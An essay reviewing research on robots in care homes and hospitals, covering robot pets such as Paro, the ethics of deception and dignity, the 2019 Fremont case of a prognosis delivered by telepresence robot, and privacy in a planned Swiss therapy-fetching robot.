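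About two-thirds of the staff who answered the questionnaire thought robots could be useful in a care facility, but only 35 of 66 liked the idea of sharing their own workplace with one.

### Curious residents and divided staff

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers studied each group. Staff had to consider working with the robot permanently, while residents encountered it as a diversion on the way to the hairdresser and were never asked whether they wanted it to stay. Some older people in the lobby did object, telling their visitors that there was already too much technology in their lives and that the robot would end up replacing the carers.

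Some staff had the same fear. Three of the ten interviewees thought the robot might take jobs, and seven hoped that people, not robots, would look after them in their own old age. Staff also had little reason to want the robot, since it did none of their work and even asked them for help. Of six interviewees who had come across it calling out, two helped it and four fetched somebody else because they did not know what to do or were afraid of breaking it.

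Staff's fear of losing their jobs seems to have faded. In *Pflegeroboter aus Sicht der Geriatrie*, an account from the hospital's own research academy, Gisinger (2018) recalls that staff were much more reserved than patients, especially at first, but that the project allayed their fears of being replaced. The researcher Denise Hebesberger makes the same point in Quartz's *Meet Henry, he'll be taking care of you when you're old*. Both worked on the project and had reason to view its reception favourably.

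Evidence from Japan suggests that carers may have reason to worry about robots, but more because of the kind of contracts new staff get than because of job losses. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports that nursing homes that adopted robots employed about 26% more people as a result. All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time.

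### Signals of what the robot will do next

Of 45 staff who answered a question about the Vienna robot's behaviour, 25 did not find it predictable. Most found it easy to walk past the robot (87%), but 40% found it difficult when the robot had to get out of their way. When the robot has to move, the person no longer decides what happens and has to guess whether it has detected her and which way it will go, and interviewees knew neither. The robot also frightened people when it appeared suddenly.

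Two people meeting in a corridor show which way they are going with a glance or a turn of the shoulders. The researchers suggested that the robot could do the same with signals such as flashing lights or a head that turns in the direction of travel. These would help a nurse in a hurry, and would matter even more to a resident who is afraid of falling and needs time to change course. But a light is only useful to people who know what it means, and a resident with dementia may have to relearn that every day.

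### Leading a walking group

For a later deployment, the hospital's physiotherapists proposed that the robot join their existing indoor Nordic walking groups for people with severe dementia. *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) reports that it accompanied the groups twice a week for a month. It drove ahead to set the pace, played music, and stopped to let the group catch up.

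The therapists thought the robot improved the mood and held the group together. Participants sang, clapped and danced. One restless woman used the robot as a point of orientation and stayed closer to the others, and a participant who had lost the ability to speak could join in through the music. About six in ten tried to interact with the robot, three only looked at it, and one woman ignored it. Even a screen with a single button marked "continue" confused people, who forgot what the button was for or held it down.

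The therapists controlled the robot with a marker that they wore upside down on a lanyard. Holding the marker upright in front of the robot stopped it and opened the full menu, while participants could use only the simple screen. This kept confused participants from changing the robot's settings by accident, but it also meant that participants could not send the robot away during their own walk.

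Most complaints were about how the robot drove. It sometimes stood still for minutes, when therapists found it more of a burden than a help. Like the robots in the Danish basement, it stopped when uncertain, and it could also move jerkily as it kept searching for a safe path among moving people. At other times people found it threatening, probably because it could come very close or cut across somebody's path, though without hitting anyone. Gerling and colleagues point out that people often become less sure of their own movements as they age, which can make them more anxious around a moving robot.

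Gisinger writes that the project's engineers were very pleased that the robots worked at all outside a laboratory, while users were rather disappointed because the prototypes were slow, unreliable and of little practical use. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2017) report that the robot's longest run without rescue by an expert rose from about 7 days in the 2014 care deployment to 15 in 2015, and that the share of its permitted working time spent on tasks rose from 39% to 54%. They note that neither figure measures the quality of the service.

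### Learning where people want it

By 2016, the robot could run for 63 days without technicians on site. Hanheide, Hebesberger and Krajník (2017), in *The When, Where, and How*, had it offer weather, news, menus and photographs on its screen, and let it work out for itself where and when to do so. At each place it waited ten minutes, or longer if somebody was still using it, and recorded whether anyone had touched the screen. From these records it estimated the chance of use, p, for each place and time, based on the average so far and the two strongest repeating patterns, such as a daily or weekly rhythm. It then scored each possible slot for the next day:

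u = ε × h(p) + (1 − ε) × p

Here h(p) is how much the robot would learn from trying the slot, which is greatest, at 1, when the chance of use is one half. The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to learning relative to being used. If ε is one half, a slot with an even chance of use scores 0.75 and a slot with a 90% chance scores about 0.68, so the robot favours the slot it has less information about. If ε is zero, the robot goes only where users are already likely, and may never discover that the therapy wing is busy on Thursdays.

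Learning people's habits made the terminal more useful over time. But the robot learned only where people used it, and not where they minded it being there. If a resident had to steer her walking frame around it outside the cafeteria, that affected its learning no more than an empty corridor did. If the next person then touched the screen, the robot would have had a reason to return to the same spot.

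### What robot pets do for residents

A robot pet usually stays where someone puts it, so it seldom blocks a corridor. The best-studied one is Paro, a furry baby seal that weighs about 2.5 kilograms, moves its head and flippers, and responds to touch and voice. Robot cats and dogs sold under the name Joy for All purr, meow or bark. In Australia, Paro costs about 8,000 dollars, and a Joy for All cat or dog costs 250 to 300.

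*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial with 415 residents in 28 Australian care homes. Nine homes used the robotic seal Paro, ten used the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine carried on as usual. In the first two groups, a research assistant gave each resident the seal and left them alone with it for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. Other assistants coded videos of the residents' behaviour. The table shows effect sizes, and the researchers treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

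| After ten weeks | Paro compared with the disabled seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

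Paro was thus better than a soft toy at holding residents' attention, but not clearly better at calming or pleasing them. Its effect on agitation was tiny, and the staff who dealt with it every day did not report a difference. Other trials are also inconclusive. The review *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* found five controlled trials of pet robots' effect on agitation, of which three showed small reductions and two showed none.

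A newer trial tested whether more time with the seal would help. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, placed Paro in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for an hour, either once or three times a week. After a month, caregivers' reported burden had fallen more in the three-times-a-week group, by about 3.3 points on a questionnaire. The difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The pandemic cut the study short at 85 residents, there was no group without a robot, and the care workers who filled in the questionnaire presumably knew how often the seal was there. One of the researchers also works at the institute that developed Paro. The result is encouraging for staff, but it is little evidence of whether residents felt better.

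### A Japanese care home turns its robots down

James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. He watched how staff worked before the robots came, and what happened during and after six-week trials of three robots: Paro, the talking humanoid Pepper, and Hug, a machine that lifts people.

Hug had the most obvious use, since the staff, most of whom had back pain, lifted residents by hand. Yet they rejected it perhaps more firmly than the other robots. In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright explains that staff wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move a resident "like a piece of luggage". Someone also had to clean, store, update and move all three robots, and nobody had counted this work. According to Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the home's director decided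 that none of the robots had saved enough time.

The reaction to Hug is a reason to be cautious about surveys of staff who haven't used the robot. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of what nursing staff wanted from robots that had not yet been built or installed. Staff wanted help with physically demanding tasks and were divided over social ones. On that evidence, a manager would buy a lifting robot first. But staff who imagine a lifting robot probably think of an end to their back pain, and see a resident hanging in it only when they use one.

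Residents may also judge dignity differently from the people who care for them. Gisinger reports that patients in the Austrian projects preferred technical help to human help with washing and using the toilet if it let them stay independent. Allison notes that some residents at Sakura did not mind the robots or actively welcomed them, particularly the robot seal Paro, but the staff objected. The staff had good reasons, but when the robots left, residents who had enjoyed Paro lost it because of the staff's idea of good care.

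### Does a robot pet deceive?

Critics have long objected that robot pets deceive people, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow did early on in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). In the case of dementia, they argue that a resident believes the robot is alive, that makers and staff encourage this belief, and that her comfort depends on it. They hold that it is wrong to comfort an adult with something others know to be false.

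Some residents know that the robot is a machine and like it anyway, as people like a puppet or a film character, so nobody has deceived them. These residents may benefit most. The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. But other residents think the robot is an animal, and a resident's understanding may change from day to day.

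Staff sometimes encourage residents' belief that a robot pet is a real animal. Koh, Toomey and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, interviewed 22 managers and health workers from eight Irish homes, three of which had robot cats or dogs. One interviewee said that if a man thinks the robot is a real dog, "we go with that". Staff in dementia care often do the same when a resident talks about her dead husband as if he were alive, since correcting her would make her grieve again. Most interviewees were comfortable with letting residents believe the robot was real, but one wanted to give the robots only to residents who could tell the difference, because the others might become distressed at never seeing the animal eat.

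The Australian trial offers some evidence on whether the comfort depends on the false belief that the seal is alive. Residents showed about as much pleasure with the disabled seal as with the working one. If the illusion of life were the main source of comfort, the seal that moved and called should have done clearly better. This is not conclusive, because someone with advanced dementia may also take a motionless toy for a living animal.

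Defenders answer the moral claim by saying that a person who can no longer retain the truth gains little from hearing it but does gain from an hour of calm. Koh and colleagues note that the ethical debate has moved towards admitting the deception and weighing its effects. This seems right for a resident who strokes a robot cat and falls asleep, but it does not excuse every use of the fiction. In one Irish home, staff told a man who refused his nutritional supplements that his robot "won't like it if you don't take your supplement". The supplement was good for him, but staff were using his affection for the robot to overcome his refusal, which is much harder to defend than not correcting him.

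### Does it infantilise?

The complaint about infantilisation is that soft toys are for children, so giving one to an adult treats her as a child and takes away some of her dignity, even if she enjoys it. This complaint applies whatever the resident believes. Observed comfort is a weaker reply here, because people can enjoy being patronised. A daughter who finds her mother, a retired judge, with a toy cat on her lap may be upset however content her mother looks.

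Much depends on how staff offer the robot. Putting a robot seal in someone's lap and telling her to play with it is different from asking whether she would like the cat today. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week programme at a care home near Brisbane in which staff brought two kinds of robot pet to each session and let the resident choose. Residents chose cats and dogs but never the bird. One woman who usually preferred dogs picked the cat, which staff could not have predicted from her history. The home had once had a robot seal, but it ended up in a cupboard because residents could not relate to it.

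Only seven residents took part, and a member of staff was present at every session, so some of the benefit may have come from having company. But one woman who walked about almost constantly sat down with a robot pet and sometimes fell asleep, and another resident's daughter said her mother had begun leaving her room. Staff also used the pets to get into the rooms of residents who usually refused to let them in, which was kind to lonely people but also a way around that refusal.

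Addressing one of these objections makes the other worse. The Irish interviewees thought a realistic robot was less infantilising, but it is also easier to mistake for an animal. An obvious toy deceives fewer people but looks more childish, so a home has to decide which risk matters more for a particular resident.

### Whose cat is it?

Staff have to decide who gets a care home's robot cat and when, because it doesn't belong to one resident or choose its own company as a real cat might. Many of Koh and colleagues' Irish interviewees thought residents should not have to share a robot pet, and people who had used the pets said residents were often reluctant to share them. One woman would not let anybody else have the cat, so the home was trying to get more.

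Price largely determines which homes can follow this advice. A home might buy several robot cats for the residents who want them, but it will probably have to share a Paro seal. Inoue and colleagues provided one Paro for every four or five participants and asked staff to step in if anyone monopolised it. After an hour, staff announced that it was time to put it away. Even the cheap pets were scarce in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), a study run before and during the pandemic, in which four homes in Cornwall each received one cat and one dog for four months.

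Hygiene rules can unintentionally decide who owns a robot pet. The fur is part of the appeal but is hard to clean. In one Irish home, only one resident was allowed to touch the robot, to prevent cross-infection, which in effect made it hers. Another home threw its robot cat away during the COVID-19 pandemic. That may have been the safest choice, but to a resident who believed the cat was alive, someone had taken her pet when her family could not visit.

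The hardest case is a resident who will not give up a robot pet. At one Irish home, a woman became so attached to a robot cat that she stopped eating and wanted to feed it instead, and staff took it away. They had to intervene because missing meals is dangerous, but pulling the cat out of her arms would violate a social norm even if the home owned it. Staff could put the cat on a chair beside her at lunch, offer her something else to hold, or wait until she puts it down. The staff at this home discussed the problem at handover meetings and adjusted how they used the pet.

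The interests of other residents matter too. Interviewees mentioned jealousy, and in one communal room a robot cat so annoyed a bystander who could not easily leave that staff removed it, although others were enjoying it. Giving a resident a robot pet in her own room avoids this problem, but then the pet no longer brings people together.

### Who decides

Care staff disagree about who should be in charge of robot pets. Some of the Irish nurses and activity coordinators saw them as one more activity to fit into the day. The occupational therapists wanted a formal assessment of the resident's grip, senses and understanding, and one spoke of a "prescription" for how long to use the pet. There is a safety reason for an assessment, since a resident who cannot lift a 2.5-kilogram robot seal off her lap may be unable to get up, and the robot would in effect restrain her. But some of the homes had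 no occupational therapist, and the pets will go unused if every session requires an assessment.

Interviewees also wanted one person to be responsible for cleaning, charging and storing the robot, and everybody to know how to use it. This sensible division would have helped with the hospitals' shared delivery robots too. It doesn't settle who may refuse the robot. The Vienna therapists could stop it with a marker, and the director at Sakura could send it back. In the Australian trial, the assistants asked the resident for verbal agreement at every session. Any home could copy this simple rule, which gives the resident holding the robot seal some control.

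### Companions that talk

People who hear a robot talk expect it to understand them, which they do not expect of a purring robot cat. Gerling and colleagues therefore turned off their robot's speech for the walking groups, but many participants still treated it as a conversation partner. Earlier talking robots showed some promise. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* lists a trial in which the small humanoid Nao reduced loneliness, but the trial had no control group, so the visits themselves may have helped.

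Language models have since made real conversation possible, and some recent work does without a robot body. In May 2026, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) described a project in which researchers held workshops with residents and carers in Viennese nursing homes and found that many of the uses participants wanted did not need a robot. One prototype, Calls of Care, looks like an old landline telephone. It rings people with dementia, and an AI voice chats with them about their day and their past. The researchers are still testing it and have not reported how residents respond.

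A telephone is easy to clean and cannot block a corridor, but it makes the problem of deception worse. A resident can feel the motor in a robot cat or notice that it never eats, but she has almost no way to tell that a voice on the telephone is artificial, and all her life such voices have belonged to people. The system goes along with her version of reality, as the carers do with the dog. Staff can at least see when this upsets her, but they may not be in the room when the telephone rings.

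The same project is testing a clip-on microphone that records carers' conversations with residents and drafts the care notes. The system deletes the audio immediately and keeps only information relevant to care. Reinhard Kletter, who developed it, points out that even small talk can contain such information. A resident who mentions at breakfast that she slept badly may not expect the remark to be recorded in her file.

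## A terminal prognosis delivered by video robot: dignity at the bedside

Patients know that a real person is speaking through a telepresence robot. They expect the same manners from a doctor on a screen as from a doctor in the room, but some of those manners are difficult to keep through a robot. In the best-known example, from March 2019, a doctor on a robot's screen told Ernest Quintana, a patient at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Fremont, California, that he would probably die soon.

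### The evening visit

Quintana was 78 and had chronic lung disease. He was unable to breathe when an ambulance brought him in on Sunday 3 March. *Doctor on video screen told a man he was near death*, a New York Times report that Pulse Uganda republished, adds that this was his third admission in 15 days and that his family understood his time was running out. While the family waited for scan results, his wife and his daughter Catherine went home to shower. His granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, stayed with him in intensive care.

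CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) reports that a nurse looked in to say a doctor would be making his rounds. A robot then rolled in with a doctor on its screen, and Wilharm assumed the visit was routine. The doctor told them there was "no lung left" and suggested morphine. When Wilharm asked whether the next step was hospice care at home, the doctor answered, "I don't know if he's going to get home."

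Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear. The robot was on that side of the bed and could not get to the other, so Wilharm had to repeat the doctor's words. She also had to ask her grandfather whether he wanted the morphine. His daughter told ABC7 News that he said he guessed he was going to go quickly, and put his head down. After the visit he told Wilharm who should get what and made her promise to look after her grandmother.

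Accounts disagree on some basic facts. Krasniansky's *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* gives Quintana's age as 79 and that of his granddaughter, Wilharm, as 16, and dates the conversation to 5 March. The Associated Press story published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Robot tells California man he's dying; hospital defends telemedicine* gives their ages as 78 and 33, as most reports do. The conversation probably took place on Monday 4 March, because CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* says he heard the news on Monday and died the next day. The New York Times says he died two days after the conversation. Wilharm's age matters most for judging the hospital, since leaving a 16-year-old to pass on such news would be considerably worse.

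### What people expect of someone who brings such news

Doctors learn some of these expectations in training. In *Bad news should be delivered in person, not via a machine*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, a doctor recalls learning to find a quiet room, have tissues ready and have loved ones present if possible. Nobody taught her to give the news face to face, which she had thought too obvious to mention.

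Patients also care about who gives them the news. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (2026), a study from an Islamic cultural context, found that most respondents wanted the head of the medical team to tell them, and 89% wanted to be told face to face. Quintana's granddaughter did not recognise the doctor who told him. For *Nothing is going to replace an in-person visit*, Cole, Crooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 70 residents, relatives, staff and doctors from Canadian care homes. The interviewees thought remote visits were unsuitable for first meetings and for conversations about the end of life, and the Fremont visit was apparently both. However, only four of the 26 residents had seen a doctor remotely, so most of the residents were describing what they would want.

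A doctor at the bedside can sit at eye level with the patient. Wilharm described the robot as tall, and a man lying in bed has to look up at a screen fixed at standing height. Eye contact is awkward on video at any height. Joel Zivot, an intensive care doctor who defended giving such news remotely, described looking into the camera so that his eyes would meet the family's on their monitor. A doctor who does this has to look away from the patient's face on his own screen when he most needs to see the patient's reaction.

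The patient also has to be able to hear the doctor. A doctor in the room would have walked round the bed to Quintana's better ear. The ethicist Alex John London, quoted in BioEdge, said that nobody would want to ask a patient's loved one to relay such news, and that doing so put distance between the family and the doctor. Talking to an adult through a relative also comes close to treating him as a child.

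Warning matters both before and during the conversation. Klugman, in *Delivering Bad News Via Robot*, sets out a protocol called SPIKES, which has six steps:

1. Setting: find a private place and ask the patient to invite anyone he wants with him.
2. Perception: ask what he thinks is going on.
3. Invitation: ask how much he wants to know.
4. Knowledge: give the news, starting with a "warning shot", such as saying that the results are not what the doctor had hoped.
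5. Emotion: acknowledge how he feels.
6. Strategy: agree on what happens next.

The only notice Wilharm described in Fremont was that a doctor would be making his rounds. With a proper warning, the patient's wife and daughter could have delayed their showers or hurried back.

Finally, people expect the person who brings the news to stay for a while, as did most respondents in the cancer study. A doctor on a screen can stay connected but cannot hold a hand, and silence is difficult over video. For *Citizens' perceptions of the ethics of telepalliative care*, Krieckemans, Cavolo and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 64 people in Belgium about remote palliative care in intensive care units. A palliative care volunteer said that when people fall silent on a video call, somebody asks whether the other person can still hear them.

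### The case for a doctor on a screen

Kaiser said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations and called the circumstances highly unusual. It objected to the word "robot" because the patient was talking to a live physician. It also said the evening visit followed earlier in-person visits by doctors and did not deliver the initial diagnosis. That is compatible with the family's account, since they knew Quintana was dying but did not know that he had only days left and might never go home.

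The hospital's strongest argument was that video gives a small hospital a critical care specialist at any hour. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* (2022) cites a study in which doctors using a telepresence robot responded to pages in about 9 minutes on average, compared with 218 minutes under conventional care. In another study, robots reduced transfers to other hospitals by 63%, so more patients could stay near home. The evidence on survival is weaker. One comparison found that 12% of patients died with robotic rounds and 16% with conventional rounds, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

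Remote doctors can also spare families a wait. Zivot's own example was a conversation at two in the morning with a dying man's family 200 miles away. Quintana was struggling to breathe, and if he needed a decision about morphine that night, waiting until morning for a doctor to arrive might have been crueller than using the screen. It would presumably have been easier to delay the conversation until his wife came back from her shower.

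Steve Pantilat, head of palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told CBS News that video meetings can be warm and intimate, and that some conversations in person lack compassion, though he did not know the details of the case. Barbara McAneny, president of the American Medical Association, told the New York Times that giving bad news electronically should be a doctor's "last choice". Most of Pantilat's colleagues would probably agree with McAneny. In *Virtual consultations* (2024), a survey of oncology and palliative care professionals, all 79 who answered the question said they would nearly always prefer to break bad news face to face, though they thought video better than the telephone.

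Bad news delivered remotely may distress patients less than these preferences suggest. Mueller, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person*, pooled studies of people who had received bad news, mostly about cancer or genetic risk. They found no clear difference in anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress between those who heard by telephone and those who heard in person. They suggest that how a doctor gives the news may matter more than the medium.

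This evidence is useful, but it applies only weakly to Quintana's case. The studies were few and small, and people who objected strongly to the telephone often stayed out of them. In a Danish trial, 151 of 492 eligible patients refused to be randomly assigned a way of hearing their results. The trial also took only people whom doctors expected to live for more than a month. A patient with months to live can call back with questions or see the doctor the next week, but Quintana had about a day left.

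### Machine, doctor or hospital?

Zivot blamed poor communication, not technology. In *The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot is Attitudes About Technology*, Selinger and Caplan reply that some people would feel disrespected by even the most empathetic doctor on a screen. Wilharm seems to be one of them. She told the New York Times that critically ill patients should not see a screen, though she did not oppose telemedicine in general.

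If the same doctor had walked into the room and used the same words, Quintana would have heard him, and Wilharm would not have had to repeat anything. But she would still have had no warning, her grandmother would still have been at home, and the news would have been just as blunt. If a gentler doctor had spoken through the same robot, with the family back in the room and a nurse sitting by Quintana's better ear, the family might still have minded the screen, but they would have had much less to complain about.

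The machine was therefore at fault for not reaching Quintana's better ear, though a nurse who knew about his hearing could have planned for that. The doctor could have asked whether Quintana could hear him and who else should be there. Catherine Quintana, who saw the recording, found the doctor matter-of-fact and without any "bedside manner". The reports do not include the doctor's account.

I think the hospital's arrangements were the biggest problem. Its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during remote consultations to explain what the technology was for and how it worked. MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) relays a CNN report that a nurse came in with the robot and stayed silent. Krasniansky, however, writes that the hospital allegedly did not provide this support. If the nurse was there, the hospital may have more or less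 followed its policy and still left a granddaughter to do the hardest part. A better policy would have made the nurse responsible for the equipment and for making sure the patient could hear, was comfortable and had company.

Klugman adds that grief may have led the family to look for someone or something to blame. Even if it did, their complaints about the deaf ear and the lack of warning were specific, and the hospital could have acted on them.

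### Ordinary visits by robot

Most telepresence calls are much happier. For *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024) studied the Double, a screen on wheels, in a hospital dementia unit and four care homes in British Columbia. Relatives called in and drove the robot themselves, and residents did not have to press anything. The researchers gathered the views of 22 staff between June 2022 and July 2023.

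Staff liked how little work a call required. One rehabilitation assistant said that on a good day it took 30 seconds to put the robot in a patient's room. A daughter in Europe was delighted that she could drive the robot down the hospital hallway. In one care home, relatives used the robot to interpret between Cantonese-speaking residents and an English-speaking acupuncturist.

The robot also connected a dying man with his daughter, who was about to give birth and did not want to risk coming into the hospital during the pandemic. She stayed on the call from home while she cooked and cleaned, and a member of staff thought the household sounds might have comforted him. The video call gave him company he would otherwise have lacked, whereas in Fremont it replaced a doctor at the bedside. Similarly, the participants in Belgium wanted bad news given at the bedside, but accepted video even for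 last words when a relative could not come.

The Canadian robots had practical problems, some of which had also come up in Fremont. Residents with poor hearing struggled even at full volume, and a roommate's television could drown out a call. The Wi-Fi often dropped. The robot weighed 7.3 kilograms, and some staff carried it between rooms because reconnecting it took too long. Once, a staff member walking in nearly stumbled when a relative moved the robot.

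Privacy was harder to solve. In the care homes, the robot stayed in a resident's room for between two and twelve months, and relatives could call in at any hour. Visitors have to knock, but a relative who calls at the wrong moment may see the resident half-dressed, or see a roommate. The robot's screen had a button for ending the call, but relatives ended every call in the study. This does not show that residents were always happy to keep talking, because some had difficulty communicating.

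Staff worried that relatives would watch them work and complain. In the early days, some covered the robot, which protected staff and perhaps roommates from being watched but meant that relatives who called in could not see the resident. Training eased the fear, according to a supervisor at one home. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that staff with good experiences chose to take part, and two of the researchers had promoted the robot in the homes, so the study may understate the objections. It also reports staff's views of the calls rather than residents'.

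### Asking the patient first

Selinger and Caplan want hospitals to ask for consent on admission, with a form that says plainly that remote consultations could include a grim prognosis. Catherine Quintana told CBS News she had received no notice that such visits were hospital policy, so a form would at least have prepared the family. But someone who arrives unable to breathe would struggle to read it, and Krasniansky notes that patients in emergency rooms may give consent under considerable duress.

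Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, interviewed nine people about living alongside healthcare robots. All nine had spent 14 weeks helping to design robot prototypes for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a rehabilitation facility. Four said that hospitals should not impose robots on every patient. One suggested asking patients whether they were comfortable with robots and not using them with those who said no. Another would offer an alternative to people who needed more time to get used to robots. Five wanted staff to introduce and explain the robot.

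These are opinions, not observations of patients accepting or refusing a robot in a working hospital. The group had only nine people, and only one was described as a patient. People who volunteer to design robots for 14 weeks also probably like robots more than most people do.

Asking once for consent to the robot would not have helped much in Fremont, because Catherine Quintana had no objection to a robot that brought "normal news" and might well have said yes. The Belgian participants thought patients should be able to change their minds as they learned what remote care was like. They also recognized that many intensive care patients are unconscious, and that relatives eager to see a patient on a screen may consent too readily on the patient's behalf.

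Asking again before each serious conversation would be better. A nurse could say that the specialist has the scan results and can talk by video now, or that another doctor can come in the morning, and ask who should be there. The hospital would then need a doctor who can come.

Toomey (2019), in *How to Think About Prognosis by Telemedicine*, argues that hospitals need a default for patients who express no preference. He compares the problem to ending a relationship by text message, which people still frown upon although they text about nearly everything else. He leaves open whether patients mainly need information, compassion or something deeper. Until someone settles that, a sensible default would be to give a terminal prognosis in person unless waiting would harm the patient.

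Consent also works better for some robots than for others. A patient can refuse a video call at her own bedside but not at her roommate's, and she has even less say over a delivery robot in the corridor.

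## A robot that fetches residents for therapy: privacy in a nursing home

A robot that fetches a nursing-home resident for therapy needs her name, timetable and approximate location, whereas a delivery robot can do its job without identifying anyone it meets. The fetching robot may also have to enter the resident's bedroom to find her.

Zhong and Schmiedel studied plans for a robot that would fetch residents for therapy at a Swiss nursing home. It would receive an assignment, find the resident, remind her of her appointment, guide her to the therapy room while keeping in contact with her, and hand her over to the therapist. The home hoped that residents would arrive on time and staff would have less to do.

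The 23 participants were eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers went through the six tasks and asked what mattered in each, with and without a robot. They then gave people 14 cards, each defining a value such as privacy, courtesy or calmness, and asked them to choose the three most important for each task. The researchers also held two focus groups, one for staff and a bystander and one for three residents accompanied by a caregiver. The residents' group saw a real robot demonstrate some of the interactions.

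The study records wishes rather than experience, because no robot was fetching residents for therapy. Residents who can manage a long interview are probably better able to turn a robot away than many other residents. The study is probably part of a project listed in FHNW's *Werteorientierter Schweizer Roboter* (2025), because the two share a funder and several researchers. The project's partners were a robot maker and a care centre in Baden, and it was due to end in January 2026.

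### Finding the resident

The groups largely agreed about the first task. All of them accepted that the robot could read the appointments calendar automatically, and caregivers and therapists wanted to spend as little time as possible on assignments. Health information was more contentious, and one therapist would have kept it from the robot altogether in case the robot disclosed it. But appointments are hard to separate from health information, since a weekly physiotherapy entry already reveals something about a resident's health.

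The search raises questions of physical privacy. Residents were generally willing to let the robot into their rooms, but they disagreed about how it should enter. One thought it should knock, come in so the resident could see who was there, and explain why it had come. Another said it should not enter without permission. A robot that always waited for an answer would satisfy both fairly well, but it would get stuck outside the door of anyone asleep or hard of hearing and then have to call a caregiver.

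If the robot tries three wrong rooms first, it also disturbs three residents who have no appointment. It could avoid some of this by checking the lounge before knocking on any bedroom door. In the corridor, residents wanted the robot to overtake on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal, because a fright could make somebody fall.

Caregivers wanted the robot to tell them whether it had found the resident. This would help when a resident is missing, but it would also let them know where she is, which she may not want if she has gone to sit somewhere quiet.

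### The reminder and the refusal

When the robot finds the resident, other people may hear what it says. The caregivers thought health should not be discussed in the hallway, and the same should apply to reminders. In the lounge, the robot could tell her that she has an appointment at ten without saying what it is for. If she is hard of hearing, the robot may have to say even this loudly enough for the whole room to hear, so a message on a screen would be more discreet if she can read it. One resident also wanted the robot to use the formal "you", which is an ordinary sign of respect between adults in German.

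The resident may then say no. Everyone agreed that the decision was hers, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." A therapist explained that staff always try at least twice, and that it is hard to tell whether another couple of sentences might help. Zhong and Schmiedel discuss the refusal mainly as a matter of autonomy, but they add that overriding a resident's decisions also violates her social privacy. The robot also intrudes on that privacy if it keeps talking to her after she has refused, because she has not chosen its company.

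Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026), in *Never say never*, cite advice from physiotherapists and caregivers that a robot should try three times to persuade a patient to come to therapy before giving up, and should not persuade a patient when therapy could cause harm. They tested how the language model GPT-3.5 would behave as the robot. A scripted patient said he was not in the mood, then that he was still not up for it, then that his knee hurt, and finally that he felt he had the flu. The researchers ran this script 14 times, giving the model different background information.

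In every conversation, the model stopped trying to persuade the patient once they mentioned flu. It was less careful about knee pain, suggesting in most conversations that an adjusted session might ease it, although the model had not been told this. In four conversations, it offered alternatives after the second refusal, which the researchers thought might be too soon. Residents might well find this timing about right, since they were the only group in the Swiss home that did not ask for persuasion.

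Vonschallen and colleagues then asked 27 Swiss adults to rate messages from five of the conversations. The raters found the robot more convincing when the model had information about the patient's age and former profession. This suggests that personal details could make it harder for a resident to keep refusing, but it does not show that a real resident would give in, because the raters were 36 years old on average and were judging a transcript. In the nursing home, only a few participants would have let the robot use facts such as a resident's progress in therapy to motivate her, and one caregiver warned against misusing health information in this way.

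Therapists wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused so that they could step in. This is sensible if the resident is ill or has misunderstood, but a resident who has already refused the robot several times may then have to refuse a person too.

### Conversation on the way

Personalisation and privacy conflict most during the walk to therapy. All the groups wanted the robot's conversation to suit the resident and make the walk pleasant. Residents seemed willing to let the robot use facts about their hobbies and previous jobs. Some caregivers had doubts about family matters, and all three relatives opposed giving the robot any family information. Such information can be private to the relatives as well as the resident, as with a son's divorce.

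A bystander and a relative suggested that the robot should learn about residents by talking to them instead of reading a file. The bystander would have been irritated by a robot that knew where she lived when she had not told it. The robot might end up with the same facts either way, but if she told it herself, she would have chosen to share them. Carers also read files, but a tactful carer does not start a conversation by repeating what is in them.

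Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot talk about current events, discuss personal subjects only when the resident raises them, and change the subject if the conversation reaches something sensitive, such as family. This protects the relatives well but could be unkind to the resident. If a woman mentions that her daughter has not visited for a month and the robot replies with a remark about the weather, she may feel that nobody is listening. The robot could instead let her talk, without asking for more or keeping a record of what she says.

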